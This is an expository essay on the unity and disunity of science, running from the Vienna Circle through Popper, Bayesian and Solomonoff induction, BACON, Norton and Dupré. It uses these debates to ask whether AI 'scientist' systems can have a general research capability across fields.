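# Unity and disunity of science, and whether there is a general scientific capability

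## What it means to ask whether science is one skill or many

The unity of science is the claim that the sciences form one enterprise. Some philosophers have taken this to mean that a single set of laws governs everything the sciences study, others that all scientists use the same method, and others only that the sciences can share a language and work together. Defenders of disunity hold that the sciences have lasting differences in their laws, methods or practices, and that these differences are not a sign of immaturity. The question goes back to Greek philosophy, and an international movement formed around it in the 1930s.

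Whether science is one skill or many is now also a practical question. Developers build systems they call "AI scientists", and laboratories and forecasters talk of AI that can "do science" as if that were one thing, which it may not be. Suppose such a system designs and runs a machine learning experiment and writes a paper that survives peer review. Someone who thinks research is one ability will draw conclusions about what the system could do in immunology, while someone who thinks research is a collection of crafts that share a name will draw conclusions only about machine learning.

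A field is an area of research with its own problems, instruments and standards. A general scientific capability is an ability to do original research that works in many fields without anyone having to rebuild it for each. A field-specific craft is research skill that depends on one field's knowledge and practice.

### Four claims under one name

At least four claims travel under the name "unity of science":

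1. There is one world, and one set of laws holds throughout it.
2. The theories of chemistry, biology, psychology and the rest reduce to physics, which means roughly that physics could in principle explain whatever they explain.
3. All the sciences use one method, with the same standards of evidence and explanation.
4. One ability lies behind good research in every field, so that a researcher who has it needs only the local facts and techniques to start work in a new one.

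Languages show why it is a mistake to infer one of these claims from another. Hungarian and Japanese have no known common ancestor and share very little vocabulary, yet a child with one parent from Budapest and the other from Osaka will often grow up speaking both. Her fluency is no reason to think that the two grammars have a common source, nor is the lack of one a reason to think that nobody could learn both. The example also shows that the claim about ability is ambiguous, since it could refer to a general capacity to learn or to the particular skills learned. The child has a general capacity to learn languages, but when she speaks she uses her skill in one of them, and her Hungarian is almost useless in Osaka.

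Conversely, a shared set of laws does not guarantee a shared skill. The same physical laws hold in every physics laboratory, but the philosopher Patrick Suppes observed in *The Plurality of Science* (1981) that physicists who work on solids cannot understand the detailed accounts of experimental method from other parts of physics.

Laws can apply to a thing without anyone being able to work out from them how it behaves, so the fact that they apply doesn't guarantee a reduction that anyone can carry out. Suppes gave the example of quantum chemistry, which applies quantum theory to molecules. In 1978 he accepted that it is close to quantum mechanics, but he thought nobody would ever derive it from quantum mechanics because the number of combinations to compute grows too fast, much as nobody can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation. A reader may doubt the "ever", which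 was a prediction about computing, and still accept that laws can apply where nobody can do the derivation.

Sciences can share a method without having the same theories. For example, economists and biologists can both run randomised controlled trials, although neither group's theories follow from the other's.

For AI, the dispute is about the claim about ability. The other three claims matter as possible evidence for or against it. For instance, if all the sciences shared one method, that would be some reason to expect a system that had mastered the method in one field to do well in another, though we still wouldn't know how much else the other field requires.

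### From the Vienna Circle to a "working hypothesis"

Philosophers argued about versions of these claims long before they had a common name. In the nineteenth century Auguste Comte ordered the sciences from the most general to the most specific, with each one depending on knowledge from the more general ones. In Germany, Wilhelm Dilthey and others replied in effect that history and the other human sciences need their own methods, because they study particular people and events while the natural sciences look for generalisations.

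The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, made "unity of science" a slogan. They wanted a philosophy built on logic and experience alone, and their manifesto announced a unity of method and language across the natural and social sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007), they held that the sciences could share a method without their theories being unified in content.

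Two members of the Vienna Circle, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, developed the idea of the unity of science in different directions. Carnap, a logician, took the reductive approach. In *The Logical Construction of the World* (1928), he tried to show how every scientific concept could be built up from a few basic concepts through logical definitions. He later argued that a single language about observable physical things could serve every science.

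Carnap held that the sciences could share one language, and he left open whether they could share one set of laws. Readers often misread him as saying that physics would one day absorb the other sciences. Frost-Arnold, in *The Large Scale Structure of Logical Empiricism*, quotes him writing in 1938 that "there is at present no unity of laws", and claiming only a unity of language. Carnap thought it an open question whether anyone could derive the laws of biology from those of physics, and he did not think the existing proofs that this was impossible were sufficient. He claimed only that scientists could translate their statements into one vocabulary, and did not suppose that they actually do.

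Neurath, a social scientist, wanted a unity of science that people could use. His examples were problems such as forest fires, where predicting and controlling what happens requires several sciences. For that purpose the sciences need a common language but not common axioms. His model was therefore the encyclopedia, whose articles share a language without all following from a few first principles. He presented it as an alternative to a system of knowledge, not a temporary substitute for one. The common language was to be everyday speech, of the kind used to talk about "cows and calves", with metaphysical terms removed and technical ones added. Frost-Arnold finds Neurath more hostile than Carnap to any unification of laws, since Neurath insisted that sociologists can find comprehensive laws without building them up from physical ones.

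At a congress in Prague in 1934, Neurath proposed a series of International Congresses for the Unity of Science, which met from 1935 to 1941 in cities from Paris to Chicago. He also launched an International Encyclopedia of Unified Science. Its first number, in 1938, had chapters by Neurath, Carnap, the philosophers Charles Morris, John Dewey and Bertrand Russell, and the physicist Niels Bohr. He told TIME that he wanted to dovetail the disciplines so that "advances in one will bring about advances in the others". This kind of unity requires very little of the individual researcher. Even if the specialists who deal with a forest fire could not do each other's work, their disciplines would still be unified in Neurath's sense.

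In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam made a bold case for the reductive programme in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, which distinguished three strengths of unity. In the weakest, all the terms of science reduce to the terms of one discipline. In a stronger form, the laws reduce as well. In the strongest, the laws of that one discipline are also connected in some intuitive sense. Oppenheim and Putnam did not impose this last condition because they saw no way to make it precise. They argued for unity of terms and laws, which they called "unitary science".

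They borrowed an exact notion of reduction. A theory T₁ reduces a theory T₂ when three conditions hold:

- T₂ uses some terms that T₁ lacks.
- T₁ explains every observation that T₂ explains.
- T₁ is at least as well systematised as T₂, so that any extra complexity in T₁ buys at least a proportionate gain in what it explains.

A micro-reduction reduces one science to another that deals with the parts of the things the first deals with, as cell biology deals with the parts of animals. Oppenheim and Putnam set out six levels, with the things at each level made up of things from the level below: social groups, multicellular living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. Because micro-reduction is transitive, success at every step would reduce all of science to particle physics. To the complaint that nobody could explain human behaviour by subatomic physics, they replied that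 a direct explanation was indeed absurd, but that psychologists might explain behaviour by neurons, biologists might explain neurons by their chemistry, and physicists might explain the chemistry by atoms.

Oppenheim and Putnam saw that their hypothesis could be made trivially true by inventing terms. For example, if "Tran" means the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, one can "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms are Tran. To rule this out, they tied each level to the theoretical terms that scientists already used for it, which made the hypothesis an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

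Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that unitary science did not exist, but offered past successes as evidence that it might be achieved. Watson and Crick's model of DNA had recently explained in molecular terms how cells copy their genetic information. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed networks of idealised neurons that could carry out logical operations. Oppenheim and Putnam acknowledged having much less evidence for human societies. They defined the direct support for a hypothesis as, roughly, the proportion of confirming to disconfirming cases, but then surveyed the successes. It is hard to see how they could have counted the failures, since a failed reduction looks the same as one that nobody has managed yet.

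Oppenheim and Putnam expressly set aside unity of method as a separate matter, and they did not discuss what a researcher can learn to do. Someone could accept their whole hypothesis and still believe that an ecologist and a particle physicist share hardly any research skills.

### The turn to pluralism

The reductive programme lost support from the 1960s on. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that a word such as "mass" changes meaning between Newton's theory and Einstein's, so the apparent deduction of the old theory from the new one yields something else. In the 1970s and 1980s, as the philosopher Paul Teller recounts in *Unity and Disunity in Science* (2005), the two leading examples of reduction also failed. The reduction of heat theory to the mechanics of molecules failed because temperature turned out to be mean kinetic energy in some systems and something else in others. The reduction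 of Mendel's genetics to molecular genetics failed because traits and genes do not match one to one, and because the effect of a stretch of DNA depends on its surroundings.

Suppes's paper, which he gave in 1978, belongs to this turn, and it is useful because he discussed language, subject matter and method separately. On language, he argued that the vocabularies of the sciences are moving apart as they grow more technical, and he welcomed this. On subject matter, he pointed out that a computer built from vacuum tubes and one built from semiconductors can run exactly the same program, so a description of the hardware misses what the two have in common. On method, he conceded that every science uses the same arithmetic and calculus, but he thought this went only a little way towards describing how any one science works, since one discipline's handbooks of experimental method are generally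 unreadable to experts in another.

The observation about handbooks comes closest to the question about ability. Suppes wrote that an outsider cannot penetrate the experimental literature "without a major learning effort". We would expect this if the sciences were separate crafts, even if a single capable person could learn them one after another, as a child can learn two languages. His evidence therefore counts against a skill that works in every field without further training, but not against a general capacity to learn.

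In the 1980s and 1990s the pluralists Nancy Cartwright and Ronald Giere went further, arguing that scientific laws are exactly true only of idealised models. Cartwright and John Dupré went on to doubt that the world itself has a single order, while the historian Peter Galison described physics as a set of subcultures that trade with one another. Teller is more cautious about what follows from this. He says few people dispute that scientists work with idealised models of limited scope, but many deny that this makes science disunified in any important sense, and neither "unity" nor "disunity" has a settled use. He also points out that quantum theory helps chemists understand chemistry in a way that chemistry does not help physicists understand quantum theory, an asymmetry that simply calling science disunified would not explain.

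### AI systems for one field and AI systems offered as general

The same argument now applies to machines. Most current "AI scientists" are research agents built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Software around the model gives it a research goal, and the model writes a next step, such as a literature search, a piece of analysis code or a command to a laboratory robot. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the system produces a finding or a finished paper.

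*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) sorts existing systems into two tiers. One tier consists of systems specialised in a single area. Coscientist, in chemistry, connects the language model GPT-4 to robots that handle liquids. It plans reactions, writes the code that controls the robots, interprets the instrument readings and adjusts the plan. SR-Scientist, which the survey places under physics, searches for equations that fit observational data. The other tier consists of AI-Researcher, Curie and both versions of The AI Scientist. The survey calls these general AI scientist systems, which pursue "end-to-end, cross-domain autonomy".

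A "general" AI scientist usually means a system said to conduct research in any or most fields. The survey uses the word for a design that is not tied to a subject, and the systems it covers had done narrower work. Its accounts of The AI Scientist and Curie describe machine-learning research, a subject in which a program can run the whole experiment on a computer. Tie and colleagues acknowledge that current systems transfer poorly to fields with informal methods or fast-changing instruments.

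They also report that systems built for different fields converge on a similar outline of reviewing the literature, generating ideas, preparing and running experiments, and writing up. The stages are very broad, though this similarity might encourage a defender of one scientific method. "Experimental execution" covers both launching a training run and operating a pipetting robot, and we can't tell from the shared label whether skill at one helps with the other.

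Four views bear on whether a general AI scientist is possible, and each has its defenders. On the one-method view, all the sciences test ideas against evidence in fundamentally the same way, so anyone who masters that method can apply it in any field. On the patchwork view, the world has no single order, so different parts of it require different laws and different ways of finding them. On the many-practices view, each science is its own body of instruments, habits and standards, which people acquire by working in it, whether or not the world has a single order. On the one-learner view, the sciences are many distinct practices, but a single learner, human or artificial, could master a large number of them.

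## The case that all sciences share one method

A geologist who suspects that a valley once held a lake and a historian who suspects that a charter is a forgery both work out what evidence they should find if they are right, then look for it. People who hold the one-method view think this resemblance reflects a single procedure that someone could write down and perhaps program. They have described it in several ways. Most versions cover only how scientists should judge a hypothesis once they have one. Herbert Simon's also covers how they find it, which brings it much closer to the claim that one ability underlies research in every field.

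### Judging a hypothesis

Karl Popper, whose *Logic of Scientific Discovery* came out in German in 1934, argued that no number of observed cases can prove a general claim, but one counterexample can refute it. Plutonium, for example, refutes the claim that all metals expand when heated, because it shrinks over part of its temperature range. Scientists should therefore propose bold conjectures, deduce predictions that could turn out false, and try hard to refute them. Popper did not think that surviving such tests made a conjecture probable. He also thought that science could do without induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and called a theory of it "superfluous" (quoted in Heeffer, *Models of Scientific Discovery*). In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he extended his method to the social sciences, defending what he called the unity of method.

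Popper's method begins once somebody has a conjecture. He left how people come by new ideas to psychology, and denied that there was any logical method for having them. Refutation also takes judgement, because by Popper's logic a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where Neptune would be, proposed another unseen planet and called it Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault lay in Newton's theory.

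Bayesians hold that evidence comes in degrees and that one rule governs them all. In its handiest form, the rule is that the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

Suppose the historian puts the odds that the charter is a forgery at 1 to 4, then finds a word in it that is 12 times as likely to occur in a forgery as in a genuine charter of that date. She multiplies the odds by 12 to get 12 to 4, a probability of 75%. The geologist would do the same multiplication with evidence from a layer of lake silt. Bayesians also have an argument for this rule that doesn't depend on the subject, which is that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever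 happens. But the historian needs to know how scribes wrote to arrive at the number 12.

The historian's starting odds have to come from somewhere as well. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set them without knowing anything about any field. Write the observations so far as a string x of 0s and 1s. Consider every computer program whose output begins with x, and give each program the weight 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The total weight is

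M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Each program is in effect a theory of where the observations come from, and a theory that takes 10 bits more to state starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. This is Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, as arithmetic.

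Solomonoff's scheme has a guaranteed limit on its expected error if the symbols come from a random process that a program of K bits could compute. If the gap between Solomonoff's probability and the true one is squared at each step, the expected sum of the squares over an endless run of predictions is at most about 0.35 × K. A single learner would thus give probabilities close to the true ones at nearly every step in any world that a computer could simulate, whether the data came from stars or from stock prices.

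However, no computer can run the procedure, because finding out which programs ever print x would require solving Turing's halting problem. The program lengths also depend on the programming language, though switching languages changes them by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters with millions of observations, but it may matter a great deal to a biologist who has only thirty.

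Scientists can use a related but rougher idea, minimum message length. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) derive it from Bayes' theorem in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises I(H) + I(D|H), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data given the hypothesis. To be worth including, an extra term in an equation that takes 10 bits to state must shorten the description of the data by more than 10 bits. They name parsimony, logical inference and statistical inference as core components of the scientific method, and they don't restrict the method to a field.

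### Discovery as search

Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found artificial intelligence, thought that Popper had given up too early on explaining where ideas come from. In 1958 he had proposed with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, attributed the difference between the two to the vagueness of the problems that creative people attack and their persistence over long periods. On this account a scientist searches a problem space, which is everything she could reach from her starting point by permitted steps. She cannot try every path, so she uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which step to try next. Thomas Nickles, whom Heeffer quotes, described the underlying ideal as "a faculty that could in principle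 solve any (solvable) problem in any domain".

Simon and his colleagues tested the idea by writing programs. The best known is BACON, which Pat Langley began in the 1970s. It takes a table of numbers and looks for a law, using a few rules:

- If a term has the same value in every row, within a set tolerance, report it as a law.
- If two terms lie on a straight line, record the line.
- If one term rises as the other rises, look at their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, look at their product.
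- Treat every new term as though someone had measured it, and start again.

The rules do not mention planets. Given the distance D of each planet from the Sun and the period P in which it goes round, they nevertheless lead to Kepler's third law. Here they are at work on three real planets, with the distances and periods from HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data*, in units of the Earth's distance and the Earth's year:

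| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.205 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The planets' distances (D) and periods (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This is the same for all three planets to within about a quarter of one per cent, so the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

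A later version of the program, described in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, found the ideal gas law with the same sort of rules. BACON could also invent quantities. The final temperature of a mixture of hot water and cold mercury depends on the liquids as well as their amounts. In such cases BACON assigns a new number to each substance. For mixtures, this number is what the chemist Joseph Black, who worked out the law for mixtures in about 1760, called specific heat. Black relied on measurements that were 25 to 35 years old, so others had had the data for decades without finding the law.

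In *BACON.5*, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981) wrote that their heuristics "appear to be general mechanisms applicable to discovery in diverse domains". Their evidence came from the refraction of light, the conservation of momentum, specific heat and the conservation of energy. A biologist would count all of these as one domain, in which a few measurable quantities obey a short equation.

### What the programmers had supplied

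BACON was given distance and period as the quantities to compare, though the HyperPhysics table also lists each planet's mass, density, tilt, escape velocity and number of moons. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, criticized BACON and similar programs on these grounds, arguing that the programmers had coded the situation by hand and so had done the perceiving themselves. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* and found that the smallest search deep enough to reach Kepler's law covers just ten possible terms. The number of paths grows very quickly as variables are added. For this reason, Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, calls the BACON group's tree-search method general in theory but limited in practice.

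The data were also clean. The first version of BACON worked on three invented planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27, which its programmers admitted they had "contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". Heeffer notes that another curve, P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10, passes through the same three points, and suspects that BACON missed it because its rules were set up to find Kepler's law. The suspicion is fair, but the other curve is a poor alternative. It needs three fitted numbers, and it predicts a slightly negative year for Mercury when given the planet's real distance.

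His example from optics is more damaging. BACON found the law of refraction, which relates the sines of two angles, from a table that already contained the sines. The table that Europeans had used for centuries was Ptolemy's. Its angles of refraction for light passing from air into water all equal exactly (33n − n²)/4 degrees, where n is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees. They fit because someone, probably Ptolemy, had smoothed the measurements so that the steps between them shrank by half a degree each time. A program that looked for a simple formula in Ptolemy's table would have found this incorrect one.

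Bradshaw and colleagues called Kepler's third law "a product of pure Baconian induction". Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law. By his own account, he thought of it on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a calculation error, and returned to it on 15 May. Heeffer concedes that nobody knows exactly how Kepler found it, but everything around the law in Kepler's book consists of proportions taken from geometry and music and then checked against observations. Kepler did record his steps when he studied refraction. He drew a diagram and tried eleven ratios of line segments one after another, but none of them worked.

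That looks more like conjecture and refutation than like BACON, but it is still search. Heeffer agrees, rejecting induction from data as the general model but endorsing Simon's wider claim that scientists discover things by solving problems. There is also some laboratory evidence for BACON's narrower heuristics. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using heuristics like BACON's. This shows that people can find the law that way when they are given the two columns of data.

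### DENDRAL and Adam

The computer system DENDRAL shows how much specialized knowledge a general procedure needed before it could do professional work. A Stanford team under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragment weights produced when an instrument breaks a molecule up. The programmers combined heuristic search with a large body of chemical rules, and the system reached expert level at this one task. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, concludes from this that intelligence depends on both general inference and explicit knowledge of a particular field.

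Ross King, who built the other system, the robot scientist Adam, firmly believes in a single scientific method, which he thinks originated only once, in seventeenth-century Europe. Adam searched for the genes encoding enzymes that biologists already knew yeast contained. It represented the background biology and its competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. It identified genes for some of these enzymes. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), which King co-authored, describes Adam as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. The paper adds that most programs that look for scientific models still only rediscover what people already know.

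Adam is about as close as anyone has come to building a machine that embodies the one-method view. It combines Popper's tests, Bayes' revisions and Simon's search. King's next robot, Eve, applied what he calls the same general philosophy to early-stage drug discovery. Eve screened compounds, used machine learning to choose the next ones, and relied less than Adam on explicit rival hypotheses. The cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision therefore carried over to the new field, but the team had to replace most of the particular methods used within it.

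### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, thinks there is no universal method of inference. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2003) compares two arguments with the same form. One concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other concludes that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemists rely on the bismuth argument after measuring a few samples, but nobody should rely on the wax argument. John Stuart Mill, who doubted that all the sciences could meet a single standard of method, had already been so puzzled by such differences that he said whoever could explain them had solved the problem of induction.

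Norton's explanation is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties (though sulphur, for one, comes in forms with different melting points), while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The inference about bismuth gets its justification from that fact about elements, not from its form. To save the general rule by restricting it to "uniform" things, one would have to define "uniform" without mentioning bismuth or wax, and Norton thinks the only general definition available is "the sort of thing for which the rule works". He concludes that "all induction is local".

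He makes the same point about testing. Suppose a theory earns support whenever it entails something we observe. Then measuring the angles of a triangle and finding that they add up to 180° supports Euclid's geometry, but it equally supports the combined theory "Euclid's geometry and Freud's psychology", including the part about psychology. To rule this out, we need to know that triangles have nothing to do with the unconscious, which is a fact about the subject matter.

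Bayesians have a good reply, which is that one rule covers both bismuth and wax, and the facts about each enter as probabilities. A Bayesian who knows some chemistry is almost sure, before she melts anything, that all bismuth melts at one temperature, so she needs only one measurement to learn which. She thinks it unlikely that all wax melts at one temperature, and one measurement doesn't change that. Norton anticipates this reply and counts Bayes' theorem as one more universal template that somebody has to fill in. In a later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he denies that anyone could combine the facts of the various fields into a single system that applied everywhere.

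At this point the two sides agree about nearly everything a scientist would do, but disagree about whether the rule or the facts justify the scientist's inferences. *The Facts of the Matter* (Cambridge University Press, 2022), a reply to Norton, traces the main disputes between theories of induction to different views about what induction is for, which facts about melting points could not settle. McCaskey (2020) objects to Norton's history, arguing that formal accounts of induction have not prevailed for millennia and only seem to have because they won out over an older tradition that looked to an inference's subject matter. If so, Norton is reviving an old view, which is no argument against it.

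A more serious difficulty for Norton is that a fact can be local without belonging to a single field. He discusses controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to treatment or control and attribute any systematic difference in outcome to the treatment. He says that facts about the randomisation license this inference. He is right, but the same facts hold in trials in hospitals, wheat fields and job-training schemes, so someone who understands randomisation has learned something she can use in any field where she can randomise. How widely other such facts apply would have to be checked case by case. The uniformity of elements, for example, is useful to metallurgists but not to historians.

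### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the mathematician David Wolpert proved what people now call a no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two learning algorithms trained on the same data have the same average error rate on cases outside that data, when the average is taken over every possible way the world could label those cases and each way counts equally.

It is easy to check on a small example. Suppose every case so far has had the label 0, and two cases remain unseen. One learner expects the pattern to continue and guesses 0 for both. The other expects it to reverse and guesses 1 for both. There are four possible worlds:

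| True labels of the two unseen cases | Errors if you guess 0, 0 | Errors if you guess 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets one of the two wrong on average, as would a learner who tossed a coin. Some people take this as proof that no general method of learning can exist, and therefore no general scientific ability.

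The usual reply is that our world is not a random draw from all possible ones. If you count every labelling equally, nearly all worlds are noise, because fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description even 10 bits shorter than itself. The past is no guide to anything in such worlds, so neither chemists nor babies would learn. We seem to live in one of the rare worlds with regularities, where a learner who bets on simple patterns, as in Solomonoff's scheme, can beat one who bets against them in a great many subjects at once.

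The theorem shows that any successful method contains an assumption about the world. The one-method view needs a single such assumption that holds across the sciences. Norton would say that "nature is uniform" is too vague, since nature is uniform only in a few respects. "Short programs generate the data" is precise, but it is much less clear whether it is strong enough to help a biologist with thirty observations. In practice, scientists make stronger assumptions suited to what they are studying.

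Miller and Banerjee's rebuilt BACON gives a small illustration of how the better method can depend on the data, even when both programs look for equations. They tested it against PySR, a modern program for finding equations, on noisy data that obeyed the ideal gas law or Ohm's law. With only 27 data points BACON did better, by about a factor of ten in accuracy on the gas law. They suggest that this was because BACON averages as it goes, which cancels out the noise. PySR did better on larger and more complicated datasets.

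### Feyerabend's rule-breakers

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have broken every methodological rule at some time, and that science would not have advanced if they had always followed them. His main example was Galileo. Opponents of the idea that the Earth moves pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, although a moving Earth should have carried the tower away while the stone fell. Galileo should have given up his theory if scientists must drop theories that conflict with plain observation. Instead, he changed the account of motion so that the observation no longer counted against a moving Earth, and he relied on a telescope that nobody could yet show was reliable for observing the heavens. Feyerabend meant his slogan "anything goes" partly as a joke at the expense of people who insist on a rule with no exceptions.

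Another case comes from Kepler's optics, where his calculated angles of refraction disagreed with the table of the medieval writer Witelo. Kepler told his readers to trust the calculation, because his figures progressed in an orderly way and Witelo's had evidently been adjusted. Witelo's table, which descended from Ptolemy's, had indeed been adjusted, but Kepler's law of refraction was wrong.

A defender of one method can answer that these people broke rules of thumb but kept the underlying logic. If the odds in favor of a theory are 99 to 1, an observation that is ten times likelier if the theory is false than if it is true lowers them to about 10 to 1, so a Bayesian should go on believing the theory and suspect the observation. Further testing, with better mechanics and better telescopes, also vindicated Galileo.

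This defence allows too much. With suitable starting odds, nearly any stubbornness counts as rational, and scientists can no longer use the rule to decide when to give up. Gower and colleagues face the same problem when they consider how a robot should choose between theories. They list the virtues that Thomas Kuhn discussed, including accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity, and cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler's finding that scientists disagree about their relative importance. Their solution is to build a separate measure of accuracy for each field.

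### A thin logic of testing

Feyerabend's examples count against any detailed set of rules for science, but neither they nor Norton's argument counts against three more modest principles. A claim should have consequences that could turn out false. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. Between two accounts that fit the evidence equally well, the simpler should be considered first. A geologist and a historian can both accept these principles and could easily explain them to each other.

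That is a reason to doubt that the shared logic makes up much of what either of them knows. BACON's programmers guessed, admitting they had no figures, that finding laws in data takes up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. BACON did not choose what to measure or do the measuring, and DENDRAL relied on knowledge of chemistry. Still, hours are a poor measure of importance, since a scientist might spend a tenth of her time on the part that makes the rest worth doing. Psychologists have run experiments on whether training in general reasoning helps people in subjects they were not trained in, and AI developers have since largely replaced hand-written heuristics with learning from data, so a machine might learn the shared logic and the local facts together. If the shared logic accounts for most of a good geologist's skill, she should make a decent historian after some months in the archives,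 but if it accounts for little, she will know what would count as evidence of a forgery and still fail to recognise it.

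## The case that the world itself is a patchwork

An argument that works for bismuth fails for wax because they are different materials, but a single set of laws might still explain both melting points. John Dupré and Nancy Cartwright, philosophers who both taught at Stanford in the 1980s, doubt that such a set exists. They suspect that the sciences are disunified because the world is, in which case further research will not unify them. Cartwright wrote in *The Dappled World* (1999) that the laws describing our world "are a patchwork, not a pyramid", a line quoted in *The Dappled World Perspective Refined* (2014).

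### Dupré's many kinds

In *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity*, Dupré begins by conceding that believers in unity can attribute any differences historians find between the methods of physicists and biologists to the immaturity of most sciences. Evidence about how scientists work therefore can't show whether disunity will last, so he turns to the world itself.

Dupré starts with a hierarchy of levels like Oppenheim and Putnam's. Biologists who study how organisms interact treat the individual organism as their basic unit, but organisms range from viruses, which are simpler than most cells, to elephants and octopuses. An elephant's parts also belong to different levels. They include organs such as the heart, fluids such as blood, and chemicals from large molecules like haemoglobin down to single ions. Dupré agrees that there are no immaterial things, but he denies that the composition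 of things sorts them into levels, with a science for each.

Dupré then argues that a thing can belong to many real kinds, none of which is its one true kind. He is a human, a primate, a male and a philosophy professor, and he thinks all of these kinds are real. He calls this position promiscuous realism, and it leads him to reject two other views. Many philosophers have held that each thing has one true kind, which depends on an essential property, usually its inner structure. Others have held that only individual things are real and that kinds are just labels.

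*The Disorder of Things* (1993) applies the patchwork view to biology at length. Biologists may count two populations as one species because their members interbreed or because they share an ancestry, but the interbreeding test doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Botanists at the time put garlic in the same family as tulips. That grouping is no use to a cook, who sorts plants by flavour, but sorting by flavour also follows real properties of the plants.

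If several ways of sorting the same things are equally real, each can support its own line of research, and Dupré sees no reason to expect the results to combine into one theory. Which line to pursue depends on what people want to know. He still thinks some research is better than other research, because a project chosen for human reasons can succeed or fail in describing how things are.

This does not yet show that the lines won't meet. A librarian can accurately list the same books by author, subject or size, but anyone with a full description of every book could work out all three lists. Physics might give a full description of the world in the same way, so Dupré also has to argue against the idea that physics is complete.

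### The electron in the fingernail

Microphysics is causally complete if the state of all the particles at one moment determines their state at the next, or determines exact probabilities for it, and nothing else makes any difference. Many philosophers who have given up on reduction still accept this. They also accept supervenience, the claim that two situations can't differ on the large scale unless they differ in their particles. Completeness means that the present microscopic state determines the next one, and supervenience means that the next microscopic state determines the macroscopic state at that time. So the present microscopic state determines everything that comes next, and the present macroscopic state makes no further difference.

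Dupré gives the example of typing. He intends to hit a key, his finger moves, and an electron in his fingernail moves with it. We would ordinarily say that his intention moved the electron. But if microphysics is complete, earlier states of particles had already determined where the electron would go. Dupré concludes that people who reject reduction but accept completeness and supervenience are still reductionists in spirit, and that we should reject completeness.

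He asks what evidence there is for it, and points out that nobody has investigated the forces on an electron in anyone's fingernail. Physicists can make extremely precise predictions about a very few particles. He thinks extending that precision to a human brain is a bigger leap than predicting what a hungry fox will do to a rabbit in a small pen and concluding from this that precise laws govern the ecology of the Amazon rainforest.

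Dupré thinks regularities may emerge only over many events, without exact laws governing each one, and he uses baseball as an example. Over many seasons, earned-run averages reliably separate outstanding pitchers from marginal ones, and using them doesn't require supposing that each pitch had an exact probability of success. Commentators sometimes narrow the figures to one hitter against one pitcher in day games and announce an average of .750, based on three hits in four attempts. Narrowing them further eventually leaves a single event, which has a history but no statistics.

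His argument shows at most that nobody has proved completeness, which is mainly how he presents it. But there is more evidence for completeness than he allows. David Papineau has pointed out that physiologists spent much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries looking inside living bodies, where special vital or mental forces should have turned up if they existed, and found only forces that physicists and chemists already knew. This evidence is still limited to places where people could measure, but those places include nerve cells and muscles, which are very different from two-particle experiments.

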